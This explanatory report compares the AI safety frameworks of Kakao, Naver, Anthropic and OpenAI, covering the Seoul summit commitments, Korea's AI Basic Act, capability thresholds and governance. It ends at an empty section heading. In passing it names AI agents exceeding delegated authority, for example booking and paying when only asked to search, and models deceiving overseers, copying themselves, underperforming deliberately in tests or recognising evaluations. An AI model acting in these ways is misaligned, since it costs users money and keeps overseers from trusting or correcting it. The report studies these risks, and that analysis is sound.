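# Kakao's AI Safety Initiative compared with the safety frameworks of Naver, Anthropic and OpenAI

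## The companies, their promises and the Korean law

A safety framework is a company's published account of how it identifies, assesses and handles the risks of its AI. Kakao, the South Korean internet company that runs the messenger KakaoTalk, announced the Kakao AI Safety Initiative, or Kakao ASI, in October 2024. (ASI here does not mean artificial superintelligence, as it usually does in the field.) The guidelines cover the whole life of an AI system, from design to later updates, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI*. Kakao presented a second version in October 2026. Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine, published its AI Safety Framework in June 2024 and replaced it with version 2.0, or ASF 2.0, in July 2026. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI call their frameworks the Responsible Scaling Policy and the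 Preparedness Framework, respectively.

Kakao and Naver now concentrate on service risk, which arises from how people use an AI product. Examples include discrimination, fraud and AI agents that exceed their permissions. Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate on catastrophic risk, which is harm on a very large scale, such as from mass-casualty weapons or AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop. Much of this difference follows from what each company builds and what it signed in 2024, and Korean law has so far done little to reduce it.

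Safety frameworks began with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and a first company piloted it that year. A developer cannot know in advance everything a new model will be able to do, and some abilities would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The developer therefore writes down beforehand which abilities would call for stronger protection, and tests its models for them. These policies most often address help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers set safeguards once a model reaches it.

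By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks of this kind, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of them. Naver's 2024 framework was among the twelve, but METR did not find capability thresholds in it. Kakao was not among the twelve. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it.

### What the four companies build

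Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Both are frontier developers that also sell their models to other businesses, so a dangerous ability in one model can end up in many products that other companies designed.

Kakao puts most of its AI into its own messenger, KakaoTalk. At its annual conference in October 2026, the company showed Kanana Space, a KakaoTalk assistant that finds information in past conversations, drafts replies and manages schedules. It also showed Kanvas, which lets people build teams of AI agents on their own computers. Lee (2026), in *Kakao unveils Kanana Space as KakaoTalk expands into AI interface*, reported that Kakao plans to extend Kanana Space to shopping, reservations and money transfers, but users will have to approve every payment and message themselves. Errors in these products can lose people money or embarrass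 them, which partly explains what Kakao worries about.

Kakao's AI models are called Kanana. In September 2026 Kakao had nearly finished training a version with 155 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), according to Edaily's *카카오, 1550억개 ‘카나나’ 승부수* (2026). Kakao's earlier releases include a model with 30 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many, and the smallest Kanana model has 0.9 billion. The inews24 article *15년간 세상 연결한 카톡, AI로 확장* (정, 2026) describes Kakao's plan to use small models for requests that a phone can handle by itself and pass harder ones to large models. Roh Byung-seok, who leads the work on these models, told the conference that the company's principle includes "don't use the largest model for every request".

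A model with 155 billion parameters is mid-sized by Korean standards. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지* (서, 2026) compares the four models then competing in a government programme for home-grown AI, and lists LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 at 750 billion parameters and SK Telecom's A.X K2 at 688 billion. Neither Kakao nor Naver had a team among the four.

Kakao also relies on AI it did not build. According to Edaily, the 155-billion-parameter Kanana is meant to reduce Kakao's dependence on outside models and lower running costs. Kakao added OpenAI's ChatGPT to KakaoTalk in October 2025. Lee and 정 did not mention ChatGPT in their reports on the October 2026 conference, so its current role in the app is uncertain. Kakao can filter what ChatGPT does inside KakaoTalk but has no say in how OpenAI trains it, so the decision to build the model falls under OpenAI's safety framework.

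Naver trains its own model family, HyperCLOVA X, and offers the AI search and shopping services AI Briefing, AI Shopping Agent and AI Tab. NAVER (2026) explained in ASF 2.0 that such services increasingly combine internal and external models, large and small, and gave this as a reason for reviewing the safety of the whole service as well as the model. HyperCLOVA X is still the foundation, and a company representative told the ZDNet Korea reporter 이 (2026), in *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?*, that Naver keeps developing it and increasing its number of parameters, but did not give a figure. AI Tab has run since June 2026 on a search model that Naver derived from HyperCLOVA X.

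The best indication of scale is a June report by 현 (2026), *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다*, that the subsidiary Naver Cloud was developing a HyperCLOVA X with 500 billion parameters for the second half of the year. At the end of October, 이 mentioned no such release.

In September 2026 the government chose Naver Cloud to build a cybersecurity model in the 700-billion-parameter class, based on HyperCLOVA X and LG's EXAONE. *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정* (김, 2026) describes a plan to strengthen attack and defence in separate models. The project would therefore deliberately develop skill at cyberattacks, one of the abilities for which frontier developers set thresholds.

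### Two promises made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Naver, Anthropic and OpenAI were among them, but Kakao was not. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025.

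The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what such a framework has to do:

1. The company assesses the risks of its frontier models before it deploys them and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it. It explains how it chose them, gives examples, and monitors how close its models are to crossing them.
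3. It states how it will keep risk below the thresholds, for instance by changing how the model behaves or by guarding the model's weights, the file of parameters that a thief could run without any safeguards.
4. It lays down in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line. In the extreme case it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

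Signatories also promise to be accountable by assigning responsibility and resources inside the company, reporting publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, and explaining what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in checking them.

The fourth step is the strongest part of the document, but several features weaken it. The commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only where appropriate, and judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. Signatories may also change their approach, provided that they publish their reasons. The text applies only to frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this definition means that a company whose best model trails the leaders, as Naver's may well do, can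 sign and have no obligations for that model until it catches up.

Kakao does not seem to have joined the commitments later. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that names were added once, on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. In December 2025, METR still counted the original sixteen signatories and four more.

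Kakao signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge of 22 May 2024 along with thirteen other companies, including Naver, Anthropic and OpenAI. It is the only promise from the AI Seoul Summit that all four companies share. The Korea Times (2024) reported it as a voluntary commitment. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) commits the companies to internal governance and risk management policies for identifying and evaluating risks, using the results to develop their models, and monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The companies also say they will work on methods such as watermarking, so that users can recognise AI-generated content. Much of the rest of the pledge concerns investment, training, help for small companies and access for vulnerable groups.

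The pledge contains no thresholds for severe risk, no deadline for publishing a framework and no promise to stop. Its signatories "recognize" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a United Nations resolution and the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, and will work to ensure responsible development "in line with these initiatives". That sentence is weak evidence that Kakao accepted the substance of the commitments, and such acceptance would not explain why the two lists of signatories differ. A company can keep the pledge with a sound process for managing service risks, and Kakao announced such a process five months later.

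### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026. It regulates the labelling of AI-generated content, "high-impact" AI and "high-performance" AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The last two matter most here, and they correspond fairly well to the two approaches in the company frameworks. Whether a system is high-impact depends on where it is used, while whether it is high-performance depends on how much computation went into the model. One system can be both, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* pointed out, and its operator would then have two sets of duties.

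The high-impact category covers ten sectors, including energy, transport and finance. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of high-impact systems need a plan for protecting users, a way for people to supervise the system and intervene, and records of their safety measures. They must also make efforts to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they build it into a product. In January 2026 the government interpreted the category narrowly, as covering fully automated systems. It thought that no domestic service qualified, but that self-driving cars at level 4 or above might in future. On that reading, Kakao's and Naver's services were not high-impact. Kakao's planned money transfers would bring Kanana Space closer to finance, but users would have to approve each payment, so a human would still be involved in the decision.

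The Korean law sets the threshold for high-performance AI at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the total arithmetic steps used in training. Developers whose systems exceed it may have to maintain a risk management plan and user protection measures throughout those systems' lives. Asia Business Daily noted that the European Union's corresponding threshold is 10²⁵, one-tenth of Korea's.

The figure comes from the draft of the enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in the Act's details. The threshold probably survived in the final decree, though accounts conflict. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records that the version signed on 21 January 2026 left out the draft's safety provisions. But a month before the signing, the science ministry announced that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft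 AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes the Act and decree together as creating baseline safety obligations, and Jie, writing as the law took effect, also described a threshold based on training computation.

In January 2026 the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Kakao's largest Kanana model, with 155 billion parameters, came out after that, but Kakao's models are almost certainly still below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text). The largest Kanana would therefore cross the threshold only after roughly 108 trillion tokens, an extraordinary amount of text for a model that size.

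It is less clear whether Naver's planned model will reach the threshold. If it used all 500 billion parameters for every token, training on about 33 trillion tokens would be enough, which a well-funded developer could manage. However, large models are seldom built that way now. All four models in 서's comparison use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation. K-EXAONE 2.0 uses 37 billion of its 750 billion parameters and would need around 450 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If Naver has chosen a similar design, the next HyperCLOVA X will also stay well below it.

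Even a company above the threshold would face little risk of penalties at present. The government promised a grace period of at least a year, without investigations or sanctions. After that, a company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,300).

The Act gives a legal basis to the Korea AI Safety Institute, a public body that develops methods for evaluating advanced models. Its *AI Safety Assessment* lists examples of risks that need management at the national level, including models that could help somebody produce chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight by deception or by copying themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI discuss the same dangers in their frameworks. The Act's safety duties for high-performance AI do not require Kakao or Naver to discuss them while their models remain below 10²⁶ operations.

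## Kakao and Naver: managing the risks of each service

Naver's ASF 2.0 argues that the types of risk and the level of safety a service needs vary with its field and scope, "even for the same AI model". Suppose a model misreads a price. If the error appears in a search summary, the user can click through and see the correct price. If a shopping agent places an order based on the misread price, the user loses money. Testing the model alone would give the same error rate for both services, so Naver concludes that safety work has to extend from the model to the service.

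Kakao's approach to risk starts with AI agents. Ha Jin-hwa, a senior manager in Kakao's AI Safety team, said at the company's conference in October 2026 that a single answer can be acceptable even when it is part of an unacceptable chain of actions, according to 박's *카카오 "AI 윤리, 선언만으론 부족"* (2026).

Both arguments give a company good reason to review its services, but not to stop examining the underlying models, because a model's dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a weapon, can appear in any service that runs on it.

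### The first version of Kakao ASI

Kakao has published several summaries of Kakao ASI but apparently no full text. The most detailed are Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework*, a web page in English, and *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), the group's annual report on technology ethics. Both describe three parts: ethics principles, a risk management cycle, and a governance system.

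Kakao wrote nine of its ten principles in March 2023, on subjects such as human rights, non-discrimination, privacy and user protection. Most are too general to settle a particular decision, and the one on transparency commits Kakao to explaining how its services use AI only as far as this does not harm its competitiveness. Kakao added the tenth, on user autonomy, in late 2024. It wrote that imperfect technology and excessive reliance on it had in some cases put lives at risk. It therefore promised to try to prevent people from depending on AI in ways that weaken their autonomy or endanger them.

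In the second part, staff identify, assess and respond to risks in a repeating cycle throughout a system's life. Kakao calls a risk technical if AI causes it and ethical if a person does. For example, a model discriminating because of biased training data is a technical risk, while a user making a deepfake is an ethical one. Asia Business Daily reported that Kakao ASI also covers harm from negligence and mistakes, so an ethical risk need not involve bad intent.

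Kakao says it separates the two types of risk because each needs its own form of assessment and because doing so makes it easier to set priorities. But many incidents have both causes. A user who tricks a chatbot into revealing private data succeeds only because the model complies. The split also doesn't show staff how serious a risk is, and neither summary gives a level of risk at which Kakao would refuse to release a model.

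Governance has three levels:

1. The AI Safety team, which Kakao set up in April 2024, runs the risk cycle and keeps Kakao ASI up to date.
2. The enterprise risk management committee, which handles risks of all kinds across the company, reviews the team's findings and decides which questions need to go to management.
3. Management gives final approval for release.

A review begins when a service team asks for one. A task force under AI Safety, with members from departments such as legal affairs, security and privacy, sends back comments and safety test results. The service team makes improvements, and management receives a final opinion. In 2024 AI Safety belonged to Kanana X, the division in charge of Kakao's AI services, so a product's first reviewers worked for the same division as the people who made it. This makes the committee's separate review more important.

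### Kakao's checklist and filters

Kakao's most concrete requirement is that companies in the group complete a checklist before they launch or update an AI service. The checklist grew out of a 63-question self-assessment tool. In June 2024 the group's technology ethics subcommittee, which then had ten member companies, including KakaoBank and Kakao Pay, agreed on a shorter version. It covers seven topics, such as bias and transparency, across four stages: planning and design, data collection, building the model or service, and operation.

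The company's head of technology or AI fills in the checklist. Lawyers review it, the chief executive signs it, and the company files it with the subcommittee, which stores it. The signature makes one identifiable person responsible for the launch, though that person also answers for the product's commercial success. Kakao's report does not mention a power for the subcommittee to reject a checklist. Kakao concedes that completing the checklist cannot guarantee that a service is free of risk.

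KakaoBank, the group's online bank, has its own, stricter system. It grades each AI model as high, medium or low risk. High- and medium-risk models must pass checks throughout their lifecycle, and the bank's chief AI governance officer must approve any high-risk model.

Kakao (2025) reported that the checklist now refers to a tool from South Korea's National Human Rights Commission for assessing AI's effect on human rights. A separate checklist on protecting children draws on work by UNICEF.

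Kakao's main technical safeguard is Kanana Safeguard, a set of filter models that check what users type and what the AI answers. Kakao released three of them in May 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them (Kakao, 2025). The first detects harmful content such as hate speech, harassment and sexual material. The second, Siren, flags requests that could cause legal trouble, for example over personal data or copyright. The third, Prompt, detects attempts to manipulate the AI system. Kakao trained the filters on data that reflects Korean language and culture, which matters because insults and slurs often depend on local context.

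By November 2025 Kakao was using Kanana Safeguard in all its major AI services. In June 2026 it announced an agreement to put Kanana Safeguard on the platform of KT Cloud, a Korean cloud company, along with Kakao's systems for evaluating models and for red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) (Kakao, 2026).

Kakao tests its models as well as its services. Staff used to put prompts to each model and score the answers by hand, according to 박's *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다* (2026). As models and services multiplied, Kakao built its own evaluation platform. One of its test sets, AssurAI, has 11,480 items covering text, images, video and speech. Kakao developed it with the Telecommunications Technology Association (a Korean standards body) and the university KAIST. In August 2026 Kakao promised to assess its future in-house models before release, according to Asia Business Daily's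 *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*. Kakao does not appear to have published a score that a model must reach.

### Version 2.0 and agents that go too far

Kim Kyung-hoon, the head of AI Safety, presented Kakao ASI 2.0 on 13 October 2026. It keeps the ethics principles and the risk cycle but reclassifies risks into three types, five areas and twelve detailed risks. The five areas appear to be the ones Ha listed the same day: who holds control, the agent's goals, its authority, the resources it consults, and its interactions. Neither of 박's articles lists the three types or the twelve detailed risks, and Kakao seems not to have published them. Kakao is writing test scenarios for each risk and guidelines for technical countermeasures.

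In the first version, Kakao asked who had caused a risk. The new areas concern which part of an agent's behaviour can go wrong, which is more useful for a company that wants AI to book, buy and send things. If a user asks an agent to look for a restaurant, and it books a table and pays a deposit, it has exceeded its authority. A filter that checks only the text would probably miss this, because every message the agent writes may be polite and accurate.

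Kim made the same point at the conference. For a conversational AI, it is enough to check what it says, but an agent needs a mechanism that detects, at each step, whether it has gone beyond what the user delegated. Kakao's services did not yet have this mechanism. Kim promised to develop and deploy it as soon as possible but gave no date. Until then, Kakao lacks the main tool for detecting the risk that Kakao ASI 2.0 identifies as central, though Kanana Space provides some protection by requiring users to approve every payment and message.

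Three other parts were also unfinished in October, when they were in the last stage of internal and external review. Spirit, Kakao's new draft of ethical standards, covers safety, privacy, inclusion, responsibility, user autonomy, transparency and reliability. Norma turns these standards into tasks for staff. A new checklist is meant to match the controls on a service to its features and risks, and to help staff when control and ease of use conflict.

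*Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics* (Lee, 2026) reported that Kakao had formed a panel of seven outside advisers that summer. Its members include the director of the Korea AI Safety Institute and specialists in philosophy, ethics and children's rights. Kakao said it would reflect their advice in its policies and make the panel's activities public. Lee did not mention the panel having any power to stop a launch.

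In the full procedure, AI Safety reviews a service until the risk is acceptable, and the company-wide risk organisation then approves the launch. Kakao acknowledges that it is hard to put every service through this, so it gives teams guidelines in advance, including the core checklist, and relies on the teams to reduce the risks themselves. 박 did not report how Kakao chooses which services receive a full review. This is a serious gap, because managing risk service by service works only if somebody independent looks at the services that could do the most harm.

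### What Naver promised in 2024

Naver's initial approach was much closer to that of the frontier developers. Its June 2024 framework (ASF 2024 from here on, though Naver now calls it "Beta") named two potentially catastrophic risks, which NAVER (2024) described in a post that August. The first was loss of control, defined as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was misuse, such as using AI to develop biochemical weapons.

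The August post is the safest record of the framework's original wording. Naver still offers a PDF dated 17 June 2024, but the cover lists the NAVER AI Safety Center as its manager. Naver founded that centre in March 2026, so it must have edited the file after June 2024.

For loss of control, Naver divided AI systems into three groups by technological level. It set no review schedule for "hyper-scale" systems. It defined frontier systems as those with the highest capabilities available now or in the next few years, and planned to review them every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. It deferred the third group, "future AI", until the abilities of those systems became clearer.

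Naver did not explain how to measure a sixfold rise in performance, though it suggested computing power as an indicator. Few models improve that much within three months, so most assessments would have come from the regular reviews. It is also unclear whether Naver counted its own HyperCLOVA X as a frontier system or as a hyper-scale one, which needed no regular review. Naver specified when staff should check for danger but not what result would count as a failure, which fits METR's finding that the framework had no capability thresholds.

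To manage the risk of misuse, Naver classified systems in a four-cell matrix by whether they were general-purpose or special-purpose and whether their need for safety guardrails was low or high. Naver would release a general-purpose system with a low need for guardrails and monitor it afterwards. If the need was high, it would withhold the system until it had added more protection. It would open a special-purpose system with a low need for guardrails only to authorised users. Naver's press release of June 2024 gave the example of a system for developing biochemical materials. For special-purpose systems with a high need for guardrails, the instruction was "Do not deploy AI systems".

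This was the closest Naver came to the promise it had signed in Seoul a month before the framework appeared, but it is unclear how firm it was. In the post, Naver wrote that such cases might exist "in theory". In the press release, it said it would withhold any system that needed extensive safety measures, whatever its purpose, until it had reduced the risks enough. On that reading, the fourth cell meant a delay that would last until Naver decided the risks were low enough.

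### What changed in ASF 2.0

Naver presented ASF 2.0 at a forum in Seoul on 8 July 2026. The new framework has no category for loss of control, no sixfold trigger and no cell that forbids deployment.

Naver classifies risks by whom and what it wants to protect. The protected groups are users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". The protected values are life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. Combining each group with each value gives nine kinds of risk. For instance, a shopping agent that overcharges a customer threatens the economic value of a user. Naver does not give examples for the nine combinations or define the ecosystem, and it is hard to see what the physical safety of an ecosystem would be. Each service team starts from this grid and then has to work out the risks of its own product.

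A new impact matrix determines how much protection a service needs. It separates a "special domain", where people use high-impact AI as defined by the AI Basic Act, from a general domain, then divides general services by how broadly people use them. The table compares its four outcomes with those of the 2024 framework. The rows run from the mildest response to the strictest, but the two frameworks sort systems differently, so a product might not fall in the same row under both.

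| Response | ASF 2024 | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest | General purpose, low need for guardrails: deploy and monitor | General domain, narrow use, low impact: set up safety measures, then respond to problems after launch |
| Intermediate | General purpose, high need for guardrails: withhold until further measures are in place | General domain, broad use, high impact: set up suitable safety measures in advance |
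| Intermediate | Special purpose, low need for guardrails: open only to authorised users | Special domain, low impact: set up suitable safety measures in advance |
| Strictest | Special purpose, high need for guardrails: do not deploy | Special domain, high impact: assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |

The strictest response under ASF 2.0 is an assessment. Naver says it uses safety evaluations to decide whether a service meets its standards, so it could presumably hold back a service that failed. But it has not included those standards in the framework or said what happens after a failure.

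The strictest row, the special domain, may also be empty at present. None of Naver's services belongs there if the company follows the government's narrow reading of high-impact AI, but some might if it counts every service in a sector that the Act lists.

To apply the framework, Naver extended a process it had used since 2022, the Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations, or CHEC. The original process checked services against Naver's ethics principles. CHEC 2.0 adds safety and runs from the planning of a service to its evaluation after launch. Service teams carry it out with guidance from the AI Safety Center. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Naver used it on AI Tab from design to launch. Lee does not report what the review found or whether Naver changed anything as a result.

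Naver's board of directors, through its risk management committee, has the final say on safety matters, as it did in 2024. The AI Safety Center is new, and it belongs to the office of the chief corporate responsibility officer rather than to a product team. On paper, this gives Naver's reviewers more distance from the products than Kakao's had in 2024.

Naver says it changed direction because its services use a mix of models, it is building AI into more of them, and policy has changed, notably with the AI Basic Act. These are good reasons to add a review of services, but they do not explain why Naver dropped loss of control from its framework. Naver may have decided that its models were too far from the frontier for the risk to matter, but it has not said so.

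Naver says it reworked the misuse risks from 2024 as risks that can arise within services. A weapon made with the help of a Naver service would still threaten people's lives and physical safety, so it fits in the grid. But ASF 2.0 does not mention weapons, and a service team that starts with its own product may never think to test for them.

AI agents could make control a concern again, though on a smaller scale. At the end of ASF 2.0, Naver notes that AI services are starting to reason and act on their own within limits that users set, and says it will examine any risks that need a new definition. Kakao already includes control and authority among its five risk areas, while Naver's nine categories include neither.

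## Anthropic and OpenAI: safeguards tied to dangerous capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks for very large harms, such as the release of a disease that a model helped to design. A company cannot undo such a harm the way it can refund a customer whom a shopping agent overcharged. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It reserves its closest monitoring for dangers whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI therefore promises to build safeguards before it deploys a model that could cause such harm, rather than wait for an incident.

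Capability thresholds require stronger safeguards once a model has a specified dangerous capability. The company commits to this rule before it knows which product the rule will delay, and models below the threshold don't need the added safeguards. But the rule works only if tests can detect the capability and the company follows the rule even when stopping is expensive.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, still seems to be in force in December 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's new training practices as still in progress, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one since. Anthropic's latest framework seems to be version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, in effect since 8 July. Version 3.0, a thorough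 rewrite, took effect in February, and Anthropic revised it four times in under five months.

### How OpenAI's framework works

OpenAI tracks three areas and sets two thresholds in each:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
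| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by making progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

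A model that reaches High in any area needs stronger security controls, mainly to prevent theft. In biology and cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against the model itself misbehaving before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

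The procedure has four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on each new frontier model before deployment. They test a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, because an attacker would try to get the most out of it. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert testers.
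3. If the model has crossed it, staff write a second report on how the harm could occur, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work, and what risk remains.
4. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board of directors can reverse the decision.

OpenAI bases the judgement in step 2 on all the evidence, not just test scores. It treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools may later bring out more. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the discretion of the people in charge. The chief executive's side of the company also has more power than the advisory group, since it appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them.

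For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for deploying. If the model is beyond High, it also publishes information about safeguards. It may redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI commits to outside testing only if it decides that a release warrants it, and only "when available and feasible".

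OpenAI is less definite about loss of control. Its research categories include a model's ability to replicate itself, undermine its safeguards or deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI promises to study these abilities, but most have no threshold of their own yet.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's policy used to work similarly. Its first version, from September 2023, matched levels of capability to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the October 2024 version, models then in use needed the ASL-2 standard, while models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed ASL-3, according to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*.

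Since February 2026, the policy has had three main parts. The first lists the safeguards that different capabilities call for. This list is now largely a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic separates it from what it will do alone. The second is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals and target dates for Anthropic's own safeguards. The third is a set of risk reports in which Anthropic uses evidence to argue how dangerous its models are. The policy includes rules for publishing these reports and having outsiders review them.

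Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses an argument, rather than a checklist of safeguards, to assess whether a model might cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims. The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low, and that monitoring would probably limit much of the remaining harm. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

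An argument that overall risk is low can cover things that a threshold misses, such as how well several imperfect safeguards work together. But it is also easier for a company to skew, because the conclusion depends on how much weight the company gives to each claim. Critics can more easily check whether a company has followed a rule that requires a certain protection for a model with a certain ability.

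Under the 2024 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. They also informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. Version 3's rules for outside review cover how Anthropic selects reviewers and what access they get, which could give critics more to examine.

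### One threshold in both documents

The two policies once had similar thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's 2024 policy set the ASL-3 threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help to people with nearly the same background. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so that a dangerous model doesn't seem ordinary just because all models have gradually improved.

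OpenAI tests for this ability across five stages, from forming an idea to releasing the weapon. Experts designed questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The tests also check whether a model can use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online.

Neither company could tell exactly when a model reached a capability threshold. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI began strengthening its biological safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High capability threshold, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting early is the right response to an uncertain test, but it means that the written thresholds don't determine exactly when safeguards begin.

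The policies differ more over the next level, where a model could help create weapons worse than any known today. OpenAI's policy calls for halting development at its Critical threshold. Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which it updated shortly before its August risk report. Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic does not automatically stop work when a model crosses that threshold.

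Anthropic does offer a public target. In February it set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic had built an automated attacker and compared it with bounties that ran from April to September. This is a concrete improvement in a safeguard, though Anthropic both set the target and judged whether it had met it.

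### Which promises to stop still hold

OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and to halt development at Critical until it has specified suitable safeguards. "Sufficiently" is vague because OpenAI sets no figure for the risk that may remain. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called version 2 clearly better than version 1 but "underspecified". According to the critique, the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework is not much of a commitment.

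A further clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The conditions make the exception narrower than that description, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

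In 2025 OpenAI also dropped its promise not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, and it removed the low and medium levels, which it said had played no practical part in its work. The older framework measured this risk with the safeguards switched on. OpenAI now considers it a mistake to rerun capability tests on a protected model and prefers to test each safeguard separately. That is a better method, but releases now depend on a judgement instead of a simple public limit.

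OpenAI also removed the persuasion category. In the first version, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests counted as Critical. OpenAI said the category did not meet its new criteria for severe harm and that such risks often need society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for wider solutions did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 to comply with the law, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

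Anthropic gave up more, dropping its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument for dropping the pause was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Under the February version, Anthropic promises to delay development chiefly when it has a significant lead and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

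Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would do little to slow the field, but it also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It hoped then that rivals and governments would follow, and with the rewrite it effectively admitted that too few had. The condition also makes the promise weakest in a close race, when the pressure to compromise on safety is greatest.

### OpenAI's frameworks in use: Astra

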